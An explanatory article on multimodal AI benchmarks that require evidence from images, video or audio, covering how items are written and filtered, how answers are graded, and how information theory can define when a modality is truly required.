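# Benchmarks that require evidence from text, images, video and audio: how the questions are built, what makes them hard, and how to read the scores

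## What these benchmarks test and the terms they use

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with known answers. Researchers give different AI models the same questions and compare how many each one gets right. In many benchmarks, the questions and everything needed to answer them are text. Others contain questions that a model should not be able to answer from text alone, because a necessary fact is in an image, chart, video or sound recording. Researchers use these to test whether a model can get information from such material and combine it with what it has read elsewhere.

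*MERRIN* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how its questions were meant to be worded with a simple example, which is the question of what year Safari overtook Internet Explorer in worldwide market share. It reads like something a person would type into a search engine, and it doesn't mention a chart. But to answer it, one has to find the market share chart published by StatCounter, a company that measures web traffic, and see where the lines for the two browsers cross.

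An item is a question like this one, together with its correct answer and any material that comes with it. The reference answer is the one the question writers recorded as correct, here a single year. Modality means the form information takes, which can be text, image, video or audio. Non-text evidence is a fact that someone has to get from a picture, chart, video or recording. In the browser question, it is the point where the lines cross.

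A modality cue is wording that indicates which modality to consult. Wang and colleagues give the example of a question that begins "In the attached chart", which directs the model to an image. They left such cues out of MERRIN so that the questions would resemble real search queries and the model would have to identify the relevant modality itself.

A step (or hop) is one fact that a model has to find or work out before it can get to the next. Questions with two or more steps are called multi-hop questions. Once the chart is open, the browser question has a single step. Asking who ran Microsoft in the year of the crossover would add another, and a model that misread the chart would then look up the chief executive for the wrong year.

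### Supplied material and the open web

Benchmarks differ in whether the model has to find the evidence itself. In the supplied-material set-up, the model receives the evidence with the question, for example as an image with some text or a video with its sound. *OmniReasoning* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its benchmark, OmniReasoningBench, with an item of this kind. The model gets a video and has to work out how many years lie between a mother's birth and the year engraved inside a ring. The mother's age is given only in speech, while the ring and a calendar showing the current date appear only in the picture. The model has to subtract her age from the date to get her year of birth, then compare that year with the engraving.

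Models usually receive a video as a sample of still frames along with the soundtrack. *EvaOmni* (Hu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) took one frame per second from each of its 392 videos and shrank each frame to 480 pixels on its longer side. Sampling can miss an event that lasts half a second, and shrinking can make small lettering unreadable, before the model receives the video.

In the open-web set-up, the model gets only the question and has to find the evidence itself. *HyperBrowseComp* (Aji, Ramadhan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in German. A YouTuber shows a new version of the truck-driving game Euro Truck Simulator 2 and drives through a city whose map has been reworked. He remarks that the developers put a 30 speed-limit sign on the right pole but got the pavement wrong, because the real one is cobblestone. In the real city, there is a bank a few metres back from that spot. The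 model has to name the bank's continuing operation with the second-highest operating profit, according to the bank's remuneration report for 2010. The answer is "Wealth Management & Swiss Bank". The model has to find one remark in one video, match the scene to a real street, identify the bank on a map and then read a financial report. It can go wrong at any of these stages, whereas a wrong answer about the ring cannot come from a failed search.

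Some benchmarks mix the two set-ups. In *Omni-DeepSearch* (2026), each item comes with one or more audio clips of speech, music, animal calls or background noise, and the model has to identify what is in them before it can search for related text, images or video. The benchmark in *ModalSearcher* (2026) has 100 questions that come with all the visual evidence used in the reference solution and 200 for which the model has to find new visual evidence while solving them.

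### Models, agents and harnesses

Omni-modal models, such as Google's Gemini models and Alibaba's Qwen-Omni models, take text, images, video and audio as direct input. Many other models accept only some of these. The Qwen3 models that Wang and colleagues tested read only text. Lin and colleagues list Kimi K3 as visual only, so it had to answer their audio-visual questions without the sound.

A model that cannot take audio or video as input can still get some information from a recording if other software converts it first. In *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a benchmark of tasks on websites, some agents use one tool to transcribe audio and another to extract frames from video, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, in its omni-modal configuration, receives the sound and pictures directly. Conversion loses information. Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) found in *WorldSense* that models gained more from raw sound than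 from a transcript, and attributed this to cues such as intonation and background sound, which a transcript leaves out.

A search agent is a language model that issues searches and opens pages or media before it answers. The model writes a query, reads the results and decides whether to open a page or search again. It repeats this loop until it has an answer or reaches its limit on rounds (25 in most of the tests that Aji and colleagues ran). The harness is the software that runs this loop and gives the model its tools, limits and instructions. Anthropic points out in *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that testing an agent means testing the harness and the model together.

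The choice of search tool can change a model's score substantially. With Google's built-in search, Gemini 3.7 Flash answered 31.7% of the 423 questions in HyperBrowseComp correctly. Its score fell to 22.2% when Aji and colleagues switched it to Exa, an outside search service. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 19.2% with OpenAI's built-in search to 26.7% with Exa, which put it ahead of Gemini.

The harness may also process video evidence for the model being tested. Wang and colleagues built a harness with a tool that passes a YouTube video to Gemini 3 Flash, which returns a report on its images and sound. A Qwen3 model in this harness receives the report instead of the video, so its score depends partly on how good the report is. The search tools that came with the GPT and Gemini models in the same study could not process video or audio.

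### How answers become scores

Multiple-choice items are the easiest to grade, since a program only has to check which option the model picked. But if each item has four options, a model that guesses at random will get about a quarter of the items right. Free-form answers are much harder to guess, but a correct answer can be written in many ways, and a program that looks for an exact match will reject some of them.

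Researchers therefore often have another language model, called the judge, make the comparison. Wang and colleagues took their judge's instructions from BrowseComp, a text-only web-search benchmark that OpenAI published in 2025. The judge receives the question, the model's full response and the reference answer. It picks out the final answer from the response, explains whether it differs meaningfully from the reference answer, and returns yes or no. It may accept a small numerical difference, but it must not try to solve the problem itself. Because the judge is not given the chart or video, a correct guess gets the same credit as an answer based on careful reading.

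The method seems reliable for short answers. Wang and colleagues checked 50 judgments by hand and found no mistakes, although a sample of that size is compatible with an error rate of up to about 6%. In a larger check, Aji and colleagues had each model grade its own answers in a fresh session, then had three fixed judge models regrade all 3,384 answers. Each judge agreed with the original verdict about 99% of the time, and overall accuracy changed by at most 0.8 percentage points. Judges can agree and all be wrong, but this is unlikely when the answer is a single name or number.

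Hu and colleagues used only multiple-choice questions because they consider judge models insufficiently objective. Anthropic recommends calibrating judge models against human graders, which matters most for long answers, where even experts may disagree about what counts as correct.

### A short history

*VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) introduced an early landmark dataset for visual question answering, with about 760,000 questions on some 250,000 images. Each question came with its image, so models did not have to search for evidence. Language models could not yet grade answers, so the organisers relied on people. According to *Survey of Visual Question Answering* (2017), ten people answered each question, and a model's answer earned min(n/3, 1) points, where n is the number of people who had given exactly that answer, so three matches earned full marks. About 40% of the questions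 had a yes or no answer, which gave models many chances to guess correctly without using the image.

By 2021 researchers were spreading the evidence for a question over several sources. For *MultiModalQA*, Talmor, Yoran and colleagues (2021) started with Wikipedia tables and attached images and paragraphs to them. A program then joined simple questions into longer ones, which crowd workers rephrased in natural English. One of the resulting questions is which of the actor Ben Piazza's films came earlier, the one with Sylvester Stallone's son or the one whose poster shows half of a woman's face. A paragraph identifies the film with Stallone's son, the posters identify the other one, and a table gives the years. Only 35.7% of the dataset's 29,918 questions require reasoning across modalities.

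Questions in *WebQA* (Chang, Cao and colleagues, 2021) make sense without a picture, unlike those in VQA, where the picture is part of the question. Pictures are instead among the sources that might contain the answer. One question is whether you can see a castle behind Oktoberfest in Domplatz, Austria, or behind the Tanabata festival in Hiratsuka, Japan. A system has to pick the right photographs out of about 40 sources, most of which are distractors, meaning sources that do not help or that mislead. In a harder version, it has to search a fixed collection of about 900,000 sources, which is close to a web search.

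Benchmarks that combine sound with moving pictures developed more slowly. Hong and colleagues say that earlier ones used still images, covered only narrow subjects or had repetitive questions. Their benchmark, WorldSense, has 3,172 multiple-choice questions about 1,662 videos with sound. For one question, a model needs the sound to work out what a man is doing with the fruit he is holding. The best model they tested in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 65.1% right.

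Web-search benchmarks added non-text evidence in 2025 and 2026. BrowseComp's questions had answers that were hard to find but easy to check, and all the evidence was text. MMSearch added images, and MM-BrowseComp added images and videos. Models did not always have to look closely at the images, though. *VisBrowse-Bench* (2026) notes that a reverse image search could identify the pictures in MMSearch, after which the task was only text. *BrowseComp-V³* (2026) came out in February 2026 with 300 questions over text and images, and the best models solved under 40% of them. MERRIN followed in April with 162 questions that may also need video or audio. HyperBrowseComp, from October, covers 13 languages, and about 64% of its questions need non-text evidence.

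One recurring question in this work is whether an item needs the evidence its writers say it needs. Hong and colleagues state that every question in WorldSense requires both audio and video, but Lin and colleagues found in 2026 that a model without the audio answered more than half of them correctly. Even the browser question might be answerable from text alone, if a news site reported the crossover at the time.

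The other question is what makes one mix of modalities, steps and sources harder than another. In the autumn of 2026, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 79.4% on multiple-choice questions about a supplied video in tests by Hu and colleagues, 57.6% in tests by Lin and colleagues, and 31.7% on open-web questions with free-form answers in tests by Aji and colleagues. The benchmarks also differ in subject, language and number of steps, so nobody can tell from the three scores alone which of these differences made the questions harder.

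## What it means for a question to require non-text evidence

A question requires a modality if every set of evidence sufficient to answer it includes something from that modality. Evidence is sufficient if a person or model can work out the reference answer from it and what they already know. For the browser question, StatCounter's chart is sufficient, but so would be a news article that gives the year. If such an article exists, the question does not require an image, even if its writers took the answer from the chart.

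An equivalent test is to remove everything in one modality and check whether the rest is still enough to answer the question. If it is, the question does not require that modality. Modality removal tests rely on this reasoning when researchers withhold the sound or the picture and run the same questions again.

It is easier to show that a question doesn't require a piece of evidence than to show that it does, because the definition covers every sufficient set. A single web page with the crossover year would show that the chart is unnecessary, while failing to find such a page in a hundred searches would only make it likely that the chart is needed.

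A step can also require an image even when the question as a whole can be answered without it. Wang and colleagues told their question writers that at least one reasoning step must need non-text evidence. The longer version of the browser question asks who ran Microsoft in the year of the crossover, and the exact year may appear only in the chart. But chief executives often keep the job for many years (Steve Ballmer ran Microsoft from 2000 to 2014), so a model that knows roughly when the crossover happened may name the right person without finding the exact year.

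### What the requirement depends on

A question can require a video for one model and not for another, because a model that remembers the answer needs no evidence. Wang and colleagues ran nine models on MERRIN without a search tool, and accuracy ranged from 8.0% for Qwen3-30B to 24.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some of the correct answers may have been lucky guesses, but others probably came from memory.

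For *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026), Zhang, Zeng and colleagues gave volunteers multiple-choice questions about images from three benchmarks, hiding the image from some people and the question from others. One question asks for the capital of Wyoming and includes a map with the state highlighted. Someone who knows the state capitals can answer without the map, and the map doesn't help someone who doesn't know them. The researchers acknowledge that their results depend on the volunteers' background knowledge.

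On the open web, whether a question requires non-text evidence also depends on what people have written. An image that is the only source of a fact in April may be one of several sources by June. Wang and colleagues list changes in web content as a limitation of MERRIN, since pages can be added or removed.

Answer options can also remove the need for non-text evidence. Another item that Zhang and colleagues discuss asks which object in the image has a green blanket on its back, and the options are bicycle, car, horse and building. Most people would choose the horse without seeing the image. Without the options, a dog or a camel would be just as reasonable, and people would need the image to decide.

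"Sufficient" can also be read strictly or loosely. In the horse example, the wording makes a horse by far the most likely answer, but somebody could have draped a blanket over a bicycle. The item requires the image if sufficient evidence has to rule out every other answer, but not if it only has to lead a sensible person to the right option. Zhang and colleagues use the looser standard and count a modality as sufficient when at least three of five people answer correctly with it. This standard is more useful for interpreting scores because a benchmark gives full credit for a well-informed guess.

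Results from Lin and colleagues suggest that answer options affect models too. Given only the picture track of the videos in OmniReasoningBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 22.4% of the multiple-choice questions right but only 7.5% of the open-ended ones. With only the sound, it got 26.1% and 14.7%. The two formats use different questions, so the options may not account for the whole gap.

### Three claims of different strength

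Wang and colleagues claim that every MERRIN question needs some non-text evidence, but this leaves open which kind. Suppose a question depends on the colour of a singer's jacket at a concert. Nobody wrote the colour down, but press photographs and a video show it. The question requires non-text evidence, but it doesn't specifically require an image or a video, because either would show the colour.

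Lin and colleagues make the stronger claim that OmniReasoningBench questions require both audio and visual evidence. Their question about the mother and the ring, which combines a spoken age with dates shown on screen, fits this description. To support such a claim, researchers have to show separately that a question can't be answered without the sound and that it can't be answered without the picture.

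A much weaker claim is that models score higher when they have non-text evidence. On Daily-Omni, an earlier benchmark of questions about videos with sound, Lin and colleagues found that a model given only the picture got 68.8% right, while a related model that also had the sound got 84.6%. The sound probably helped, although the two models may differ in other ways. But the averages don't show whether any question requires sound. About a sixth of the questions might need it and the rest not, or sound might make many questions slightly easier without being essential to any.

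Evidence can also be necessary without raising a model's score. If a question depends on a gauge that is too small for current models to read, giving them the photograph will not improve their answers, even though a person would need it to answer.

### Splitting information into parts

Information theory can describe these differences more precisely by measuring uncertainty in bits. A yes-or-no answer has one bit of uncertainty if both options are equally likely. The mutual information between a source X and an answer Y, written I(Y; X), is the average number of bits by which knowing the source reduces uncertainty about the answer.

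Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed a way to divide up the information that several sources give about the same thing. It is called partial information decomposition. For a text T and an image V, there are four parts. Redundant information (R) is available from either source. Unique information is available from only one of them (U₁ for the text, U₂ for the image). Synergistic information (S) is available only from the two together. The parts add up as follows:

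- I(Y; T) = R + U₁
- I(Y; V) = R + U₂
- I(Y; T, V) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

Suppose the question is whether a valve is open, and open and closed are equally likely. In the copy case, a maintenance log records the valve's position and a photograph shows it. Each source gives one bit, and the two together still give one. The photograph adds nothing to the log, so U₂ and S are both zero, assuming no part can be negative. The log adds nothing to the photograph either, so U₁ is zero and the whole bit is redundant.

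In the one-sided case, the log contains only the date of the last inspection, which is unrelated to the valve's position. The text gives zero bits, so R and U₁ are zero. The photograph gives one bit, all of it unique to the image.

In the exclusive-or case, the photograph shows a lamp that is either green or red, and the log records whether green means open or closed at this plant. All four combinations are equally likely, so someone with only the photograph or only the log has an even chance of being wrong. Each source alone gives zero bits of information about the answer and the two together give one, so the whole bit is synergistic. The case is named after the logical operation that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

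| Case | Text alone | Image alone | Both | Redundant | Unique to text | Unique to image | Synergistic | Image required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| One-sided | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Exclusive-or | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes |

Subtracting the first equation from the third gives I(Y; T, V) − I(Y; T) = U₂ + S. This is the information the image adds for someone who already has the text. If it is zero, the image is unnecessary; otherwise, at least some questions of this kind cannot be settled without it.

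Unique information is therefore enough to make an image necessary, even without synergy. In the one-sided case, a model could ignore the log and still be right every time. A benchmark made up of such questions would require non-text evidence but would test only whether models can read pictures, although papers often present this requirement as a test of whether models can combine modalities.

Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions*, measured how much accuracy trained models lost when a modality was missing. This loss had a correlation of 0.8 with the unique information that the model had drawn from that modality. Some models lost accuracy even though the missing modality had supplied almost no unique information. In those cases, the loss was correlated with synergy (0.73) but not with redundancy (0.01).

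### From averages to single items

The decomposition describes averages over many possible cases. A single benchmark item has one fixed answer, so there is no uncertainty to divide up unless we treat the item as one of many similar items. The average can then hide differences among them.

Suppose a question asks whether a pump is running, and the pump runs exactly when its power supply and its switch are both on. The log records the state of the power supply, and the photograph shows the switch. If each is on half the time, independently of the other, the log gives 0.31 bits of information about the answer and the two sources together give 0.81, so the image adds 0.5 bits on average. But when the log records that the power is off, the pump cannot be running, and the question can be answered without the photograph. Only half the items therefore require the image, although the same template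 produced all of them.

The result also depends on whether the question counts as a source. Liang and colleagues, who used the question as the text source, estimated that synergy makes up 75% of the information in VQA 2.0, a later version of the VQA dataset, and 83% in CLEVR, a set of questions about pictures of simple objects. Answering "What colour is the car?" takes both the question and the picture, so a large synergistic part is almost inevitable when both count as sources. Wang and colleagues and Lin and colleagues take the question as given and consider what else the model needs. On that view, the colour of the car is unique to the image.

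Zhang and colleagues also hide the question when they test whether the image is sufficient. They call an item synergistic if people can answer it neither from the image and options alone nor from the question and options alone. This includes puzzles like the one with the lamp, but also ordinary questions about one detail in a crowded picture. Answering those may only require finding the detail, so a synergistic item doesn't necessarily require combining information from two sources. The researchers use the four categories in an item response model, a statistical model of each item's difficulty and each test-taker's ability.

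### The dispute over redundancy

There are three equations for four unknown parts, so someone has to define one part before the others can be calculated. The choice makes no difference in the three valve cases as long as no part is negative, but it does in other cases.

Suppose a question asks both which of two words a speaker says and which of two colours a lamp shows. The word and the colour are unrelated, so there are four equally likely answers. The sound gives one bit, the picture gives one bit, and together they give two. The equations then allow the redundancy to be anything from zero to one bit. The synergy equals the redundancy, and each unique part equals one bit minus the redundancy.

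Williams and Beer define redundancy by finding the least information that any source gives about each possible answer, then averaging over the answers. Each answer here starts with a probability of a quarter. Hearing the word or seeing the lamp alone raises the probability of the correct answer to a half, which is worth one bit. The minimum is therefore one bit for every answer, so by this measure the sound and the picture are fully redundant, even though neither gives any information about the other.

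Harder, Salge and Polani (2012) objected in *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* that the two sources provide the same amount of information but not the same information. They proposed that when the answer is just a copy of both sources, redundancy should equal the mutual information between them. That is zero here, so the sound and the picture each have one unique bit and there is no synergy. This definition seems closer to what people mean by redundant sources.

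Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026) describe an opposing argument in their review, *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*. If the four answers are A, B, C and D, the word might narrow them down to A or B, and the lamp to A or C. Both sources then rule out D, so they do have something in common. Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches to the decomposition and find no consensus on which is best.

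A measure that satisfies everyone may be impossible. In *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025) proved that three attractive properties cannot all hold: no part of the decomposition is ever negative, relabelling the answers changes nothing, and redundancy follows a chain rule. Under the chain rule, the redundancy about a two-part answer equals the redundancy about one part plus the redundancy about the other once the first is known.

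Liang and colleagues use a definition by Nils Bertschinger and others. Synergy is the information the two sources jointly give about the answer, minus the least they could give under any relation between the sources that leaves each one's relation to the answer unchanged. For the lamp and the log, the least is zero and the actual amount is one bit, so synergy is again one bit.

That definition works for two sources. Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *Reconsidering unique information*, showed that extending it to a general decomposition for more than two sources makes some parts negative. This is a practical problem for benchmarks that use text, images, video and audio. Four sources produce 166 parts, and the known mutual information quantities give only 15 equations for them.

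Whether a modality is necessary doesn't depend on how redundancy is measured. The information the image adds to the text, U₂ + S, equals I(Y; T, V) − I(Y; T), which can be calculated without defining redundancy. In the example of the word and the lamp, the picture adds one bit to the sound on either measure, so the question requires both the picture and the sound. The choice of measure does affect how much of the added information counts as synergy, so an estimate such as 75% for VQA 2.0 depends on the measure used.

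### Hard cases

A question does not require an image if a caption or alt text (the description a web page supplies for people who cannot see the image) states the visual fact needed to answer it. Wang and colleagues told their writers to avoid such questions and suggested asking about a colour, a count or a spatial arrangement. Their advice is sensible because captions usually identify the people and the place but rarely give details such as the number of open windows in the background.

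Transcripts are harder to classify. If a transcript of a speech is already online, a question about the speaker's words does not require audio. If there is no transcript and the agent uses a tool to transcribe a recording during the test, the question requires audio evidence because the words come from the recording. It still does not require a model that can process sound. The same applies when MERRIN's video tool gives a text-only model a written report on a video.

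Text printed inside an image counts as visual evidence because it reaches the model as part of a picture. Lin and colleagues reproduce a question from another benchmark, OmniVideoBench, about the letters visible behind some people after they simulate a lunar landing. To answer it, a model has to find the right moment in the video and read the words "United States". If someone had extracted the lettering and put it online with a description of the scene, text would be sufficient. Questions like this do require an image or video, but success on them may reflect an ability to read lettering more than to interpret a scene.

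A question does not require a chart if a text-only model can read the same numbers in a table. Wang and colleagues describe the browser question as requiring a chart, but a text-only model given the monthly figures could find the first month in which Safari's share was larger. This would probably be more accurate than judging where two lines cross. A language model reads a table of numbers on a web page as text, but MERRIN lists tables as a source type separate from text, so it matters whether "non-text" is meant to include them.

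Tone of voice is a stronger case for audio, since an ordinary transcript does not record it. Liang and colleagues estimated the four parts for MUStARD, a dataset for detecting sarcasm, and found 0.30 bits of synergy, 0.14 of redundancy and about 0.01 unique to each modality. They explain the synergy by noting that sarcasm often comes from a contradiction between the words and how someone says them. But their human annotators agreed no better than chance on whether the sarcasm was in the language alone, or on whether it came from the combination. Even tone can become text if a reviewer writes that an actor delivered the line sarcastically.

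Finally, someone may publish the answer as text after the benchmark is released. A fan might list the colour of every jacket the singer wore on tour, or a blogger might work through the benchmark's questions and post the answers. The item then no longer requires non-text evidence, even if it did when its writers checked it. A claim that an open-web item requires non-text evidence should therefore come with a date. Wang and colleagues plan to update MERRIN regularly. Benchmarks that supply the material are less affected because the model cannot look up the new page during the test, but a later model may have learned the answer from that page in training.

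## Writing questions that text alone cannot answer

People who write benchmark questions usually start from a piece of evidence, such as a video, and write a question that it answers. But the same fact may also appear in text they don't know about. For MERRIN, Wang and colleagues had people search the web for such text before accepting a question. For OmniReasoningBench, Lin and colleagues automated most of the work and had models attempt each question with part of the evidence missing.

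### How people wrote MERRIN

Wang and colleagues set three requirements for each question. Its wording must not hint at which modality is needed, at least one step must require non-text evidence that a text-only web search can't supply, and it must have exactly one correct answer that is short and easy to verify. If a question had two defensible answers, the judge model would mark some good responses wrong.

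Six people with a background in natural language processing wrote 120 questions from scratch and adapted 42 from existing benchmarks. Of those 42, SealQA supplied 37 and ChartMuseum supplied 5. SealQA is a text-only benchmark whose questions tend to bring up conflicting or unhelpful search results, and ChartMuseum is a set of questions about charts. The writers kept each original question and answer as one step in a longer question and added new evidence. This saves some work because somebody has already checked that step, but a model that learned the published answer in training can skip it.

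The finished questions average about 25 words and two sources. For each one, the writer recorded the answer, the reasoning steps, the web address and type of each source, and whether the non-text evidence contains the answer or a fact needed to reach it. Each question also has a label for how quickly its answer may change. Most of the answers are stable, but a substantial share can go out of date, so the "exactly one correct answer" to some questions may change over time.

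One of four reviewers then checked each question, always one that someone else had written. The reviewer derived the answer again from the cited sources, checked the wording and looked for a way to answer from text alone. Reviewers rejected about 39.5% of the candidates in the first round. Writers repaired 45.3% of the rejected questions, which passed in the second round, so about 22% of all candidates had still not passed. The 39.5% covers every kind of fault, including wrong answers and unclear wording, so we can't tell from it how many questions had a text-only shortcut.

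### Searching for a text-only shortcut

To look for a shortcut, the reviewer splits the question into sub-questions, one for each step, and makes two passes. In the standard pass, they try to answer each sub-question using only text found through Google. In the adversarial pass, they search for each sub-question again with the known answer added. If a sub-question asks who directed a film, for example, they add the director's name. They make up to 20 searches for any text that states or implies the answer. The question clears this check if at least one sub-question cannot be answered from text in either pass.

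The adversarial pass is stricter than an ordinary search because the reviewer already knows what to look for. The reviewer can find a sentence deep in a long page that a model would probably miss today but a better search tool might find next year.

The browser question would probably fail this check, because several years of StatCounter's monthly figures for desktop computers are online as plain tables. Internet Explorer led Safari by 5.74% to 5.15% in January 2019, and Safari led by 5.77% to 5.34% in February. A reviewer who added "2019" to the search would have a good chance of finding such a table and could then answer the question without a chart, so it would fail unless the reviewer counted tables as non-text evidence. The question also doesn't specify desktop computers. If phones count, Safari overtook Internet Explorer earlier, because every iPhone comes with Safari. Wang and colleagues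 use the question only to illustrate wording, so they may never have put it through their own review.

A failed search is only weak evidence that no page contains the answer. Suppose such a page exists and each search has a 5% chance of finding it. Then 20 independent searches would all miss it about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). Real searches on the same topic tend to return the same pages, so the true figure would be higher. The reviewers also used only Google, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that its ranking may bias the benchmark.

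### One item from idea to acceptance

In an invented example, a writer finds a home video of the farewell party for Marrick Island's last lighthouse keeper and counts 31 candles on the cake. The writer first asks how many candles are on the cake in the YouTube video of the keeper's farewell. That wording names the medium, so the writer changes the question to "How many candles were on the farewell cake of Marrick Island's last lighthouse keeper?"

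The reviewer splits the draft question into who the last keeper was and how many candles were on his cake. A local newspaper names the keeper as Tom Hale, so text is enough for the first part. For the second, the reviewer finds nothing about a cake in the standard pass. In the adversarial pass, they add the answer, "31", to the search and find an obituary that says Hale kept the light for 31 years. The reviewer rejects the draft because anyone who read the obituary could guess that there was one candle for each year.

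The writer watches the video again and notices that the boat that took Hale to the mainland has the number 58 on its bow. The new draft asks "What number was on the boat that took the last lighthouse keeper off Marrick Island?" It follows the advice in MERRIN's guidelines to combine a fact available in text, here the keeper's name, with a visual detail. The standard pass turns up nothing about the boat. In the adversarial pass, the reviewer finds a register of fishing boats that includes number 58, but it doesn't connect the boat with Hale. After 20 searches the reviewer has found no text that does, so this step could not be answered from text in either pass.

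The reviewer then checks that the number is legible and that Hale left on only one boat. They also give the question to ChatGPT with web browsing. It names the keeper correctly but gets the number wrong each time, so the reviewer accepts the item. The record lists 58 as the answer, the newspaper article and the video as sources, and the video as the source of the answer.

A longer version of this question could pass the check even though it has a shortcut. Suppose the writer asks who built the boat. The number is now an intermediate fact that the model can look up in the register to find the builder. It is still missing from every text about Hale, so one sub-question can't be answered in either pass. But the boatyard's website might mention that the yard built the boat that took the last keeper off the island, and a model could answer from that page without seeing the video. The reviewer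 could miss this shortcut because the two passes test the steps separately and never search for the whole question.

### With and without modality cues

If the question doesn't hint at which medium to search, a model has to infer that a boat's number is more likely to appear in a photograph or video than in an article. If the question began "In the video of the keeper's departure", the model could start by searching for videos.

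The line between a cue and ordinary wording isn't sharp. MERRIN's guidelines rule out "In this image", but they also rule out an opening that names the first episode of a season of *Rick and Morty*, which gives away both the medium and the exact source without using the word "video". The browser question names StatCounter, which narrows the search but leaves open whether the figures are in a chart or a table. A question about a colour suggests a picture, and a question about what somebody said suggests a recording or a transcript. Many of MERRIN's questions probably still contain hints like these, even though they have no explicit cues.

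Many other web-search benchmarks supply an image or name the medium. Wang and colleagues put MM-BrowseComp, MMSearch-Plus and BrowseComp-V³ in this group. These designs can't show whether a model would have thought of looking for an image, but they have other advantages, which Wu, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *VisSearch-Bench*, help to explain in their descriptions of the three benchmarks:

- MM-BrowseComp has 224 questions, and 57% of them come with visual input. Further evidence may be on web pages or in visual search results, so writers can place it at any stage. Each question has a checklist of reasoning steps, and under the strictest scoring rule a model gets credit only if it has the supporting evidence as well as the right answer. A lucky guess or a text-only shortcut is then worth less.
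- MMSearch-Plus has 311 questions, all based on images. Its writers started from a small visual detail and linked it to an outside fact, such as a date or a venue. A model has little to type into a search engine until it has read the detail.
- BrowseComp-V³ includes questions that relate several regions of one image or several different images. Supplying the starting image lets researchers test this kind of comparison even if a model is poor at finding pictures. They also score subgoals, so a model can get credit for part of the work.

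A supplied image can also make shortcuts harder to find. The question about the boat contains the words "Marrick Island" and "lighthouse keeper", which anyone can type into a search engine. A photograph of the boat with the question "Who left the island on this boat?" provides far fewer useful search terms.

A question that requires an image may need it only for the first step. Wu and colleagues point out that in some existing tasks the image serves mainly to identify a person, object or place. Once the model has the name, it can do the rest by searching text.

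Of the 204 tasks in their own benchmark, 187 supply images, but the writers tried to make visual evidence matter in all 204. In some tasks, the model has to inspect the picture of every entry in a catalogue and pick out those that meet a condition. The rules for writers require that nothing else can replace the crucial visual evidence, and they exclude tasks that a model could solve from the wording of the question, page titles, captions, text that software can extract from an image, or its own knowledge.

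Wu and colleagues had their writers choose the sources before writing the question. The sources had to cover a closed set of entries, link each entry reliably to its picture and contain facts that people could check independently. A closed set lets people check that a list of answers is complete, which is difficult on the open web. Programs then recomputed the answers and looked for shortcuts, and people inspected every task that remained. But the tasks are long, averaging 17.6 steps in the reference solutions, and few resemble something a person would type into a search engine.

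### Letting models write the questions

Lin and colleagues built OmniQA, software that produces questions about videos. It divides a video into events, and Gemini 3.1 Pro writes separate, timestamped descriptions of each event's sound and picture. A Qwen3.8 model reads the descriptions and writes a question of a given type, a reference answer and a chain of evidence leading from the question to the answer. For multiple-choice questions, it also writes the options.

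One of the resulting questions is about a couple who make travel videos. They say aloud that they upload their "top tips" videos on Tuesdays, and an on-screen graphic gives the dates of their trip to Florida, 14 September to 7 October 2016. The question is how many of these videos will come out during the trip. There are three Tuesdays between those dates, so the answer is three.

Several checks follow. Programs make sure that the chain of evidence is well formed and that its timestamps and references are valid. A model tries to derive the answer from the descriptions, and another check compares each piece of evidence with the matching clip. Finally, a model attempts the question under four conditions: with the question alone, with the sound, with the picture, and with both. Lin and colleagues keep the question only if the model is right with both and wrong under the other three conditions.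 Some of the possible results are:

| Question alone | Sound only | Picture only | Both | Decision | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Keep | The question needs sound and picture |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Right | Discard | The sound is enough, or the model guessed |
| Right | Right | Right | Right | Discard | The wording, the options or general knowledge give the answer away |
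| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Discard | The reference answer is wrong, or the question is too hard for the model |

This filter tests the stronger claim that a question needs both modalities, whereas MERRIN's reviewers only had to establish that a question needs something other than text. The filter is also much easier to apply at scale. OmniQA produced more than 112,000 training examples in addition to its 1,150 benchmark questions, a number that six people searching Google by hand could not realistically have matched.

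Luck can distort the result in both directions. Suppose a four-option question does need both sound and picture, and the model guesses at random under the other three conditions. The chance that it is wrong all three times is about 42% (0.75³), so the filter would discard more than half of such questions. This affects open-ended questions much less, because a random guess is rarely right.

A question that one modality nearly answers can also pass a test by luck. The pictures show the dates of the Florida trip but not which day of the week the couple upload their tips. The trip lasts 24 days, so four of the seven days of the week occur exactly three times within it. If the series appears once a week, a model that worked this out could answer "three" without the sound and have a 57% chance of being right. The question would still pass a single picture-only test 43% of the time. Repeating each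 test and discarding a question after any correct answer would catch more questions like this one, but it would also remove more good questions because of lucky guesses.

The filter also depends on the ability of the model that runs it. A model that is poor at understanding speech may fail with the sound alone even though the sound contains the answer, and a stronger model could later answer from the sound. When Lin and colleagues tested other models on the finished benchmark, some answered a minority of the questions from one modality, although guessing accounts for part of this. Requiring the model to succeed with both modalities also removes valid questions that are too hard for it.

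Even a perfect filter of this kind would let through questions that join two unrelated facts. One question in OmniReasoningBench asks which state a cook comes from and what colour the tips of his tongs are. He mentions the state in speech, and only the picture shows the colour. The model needs both the sound and the picture, but it doesn't need one fact to find the other. Another question asks what the person who supports Reading, an English football club, was wearing in an earlier scene on a balcony. The model has to identify the person from the sound before it can look for his clothes. The four-condition filter treats both questions the same way, but a human reviewer could easily tell them apart.

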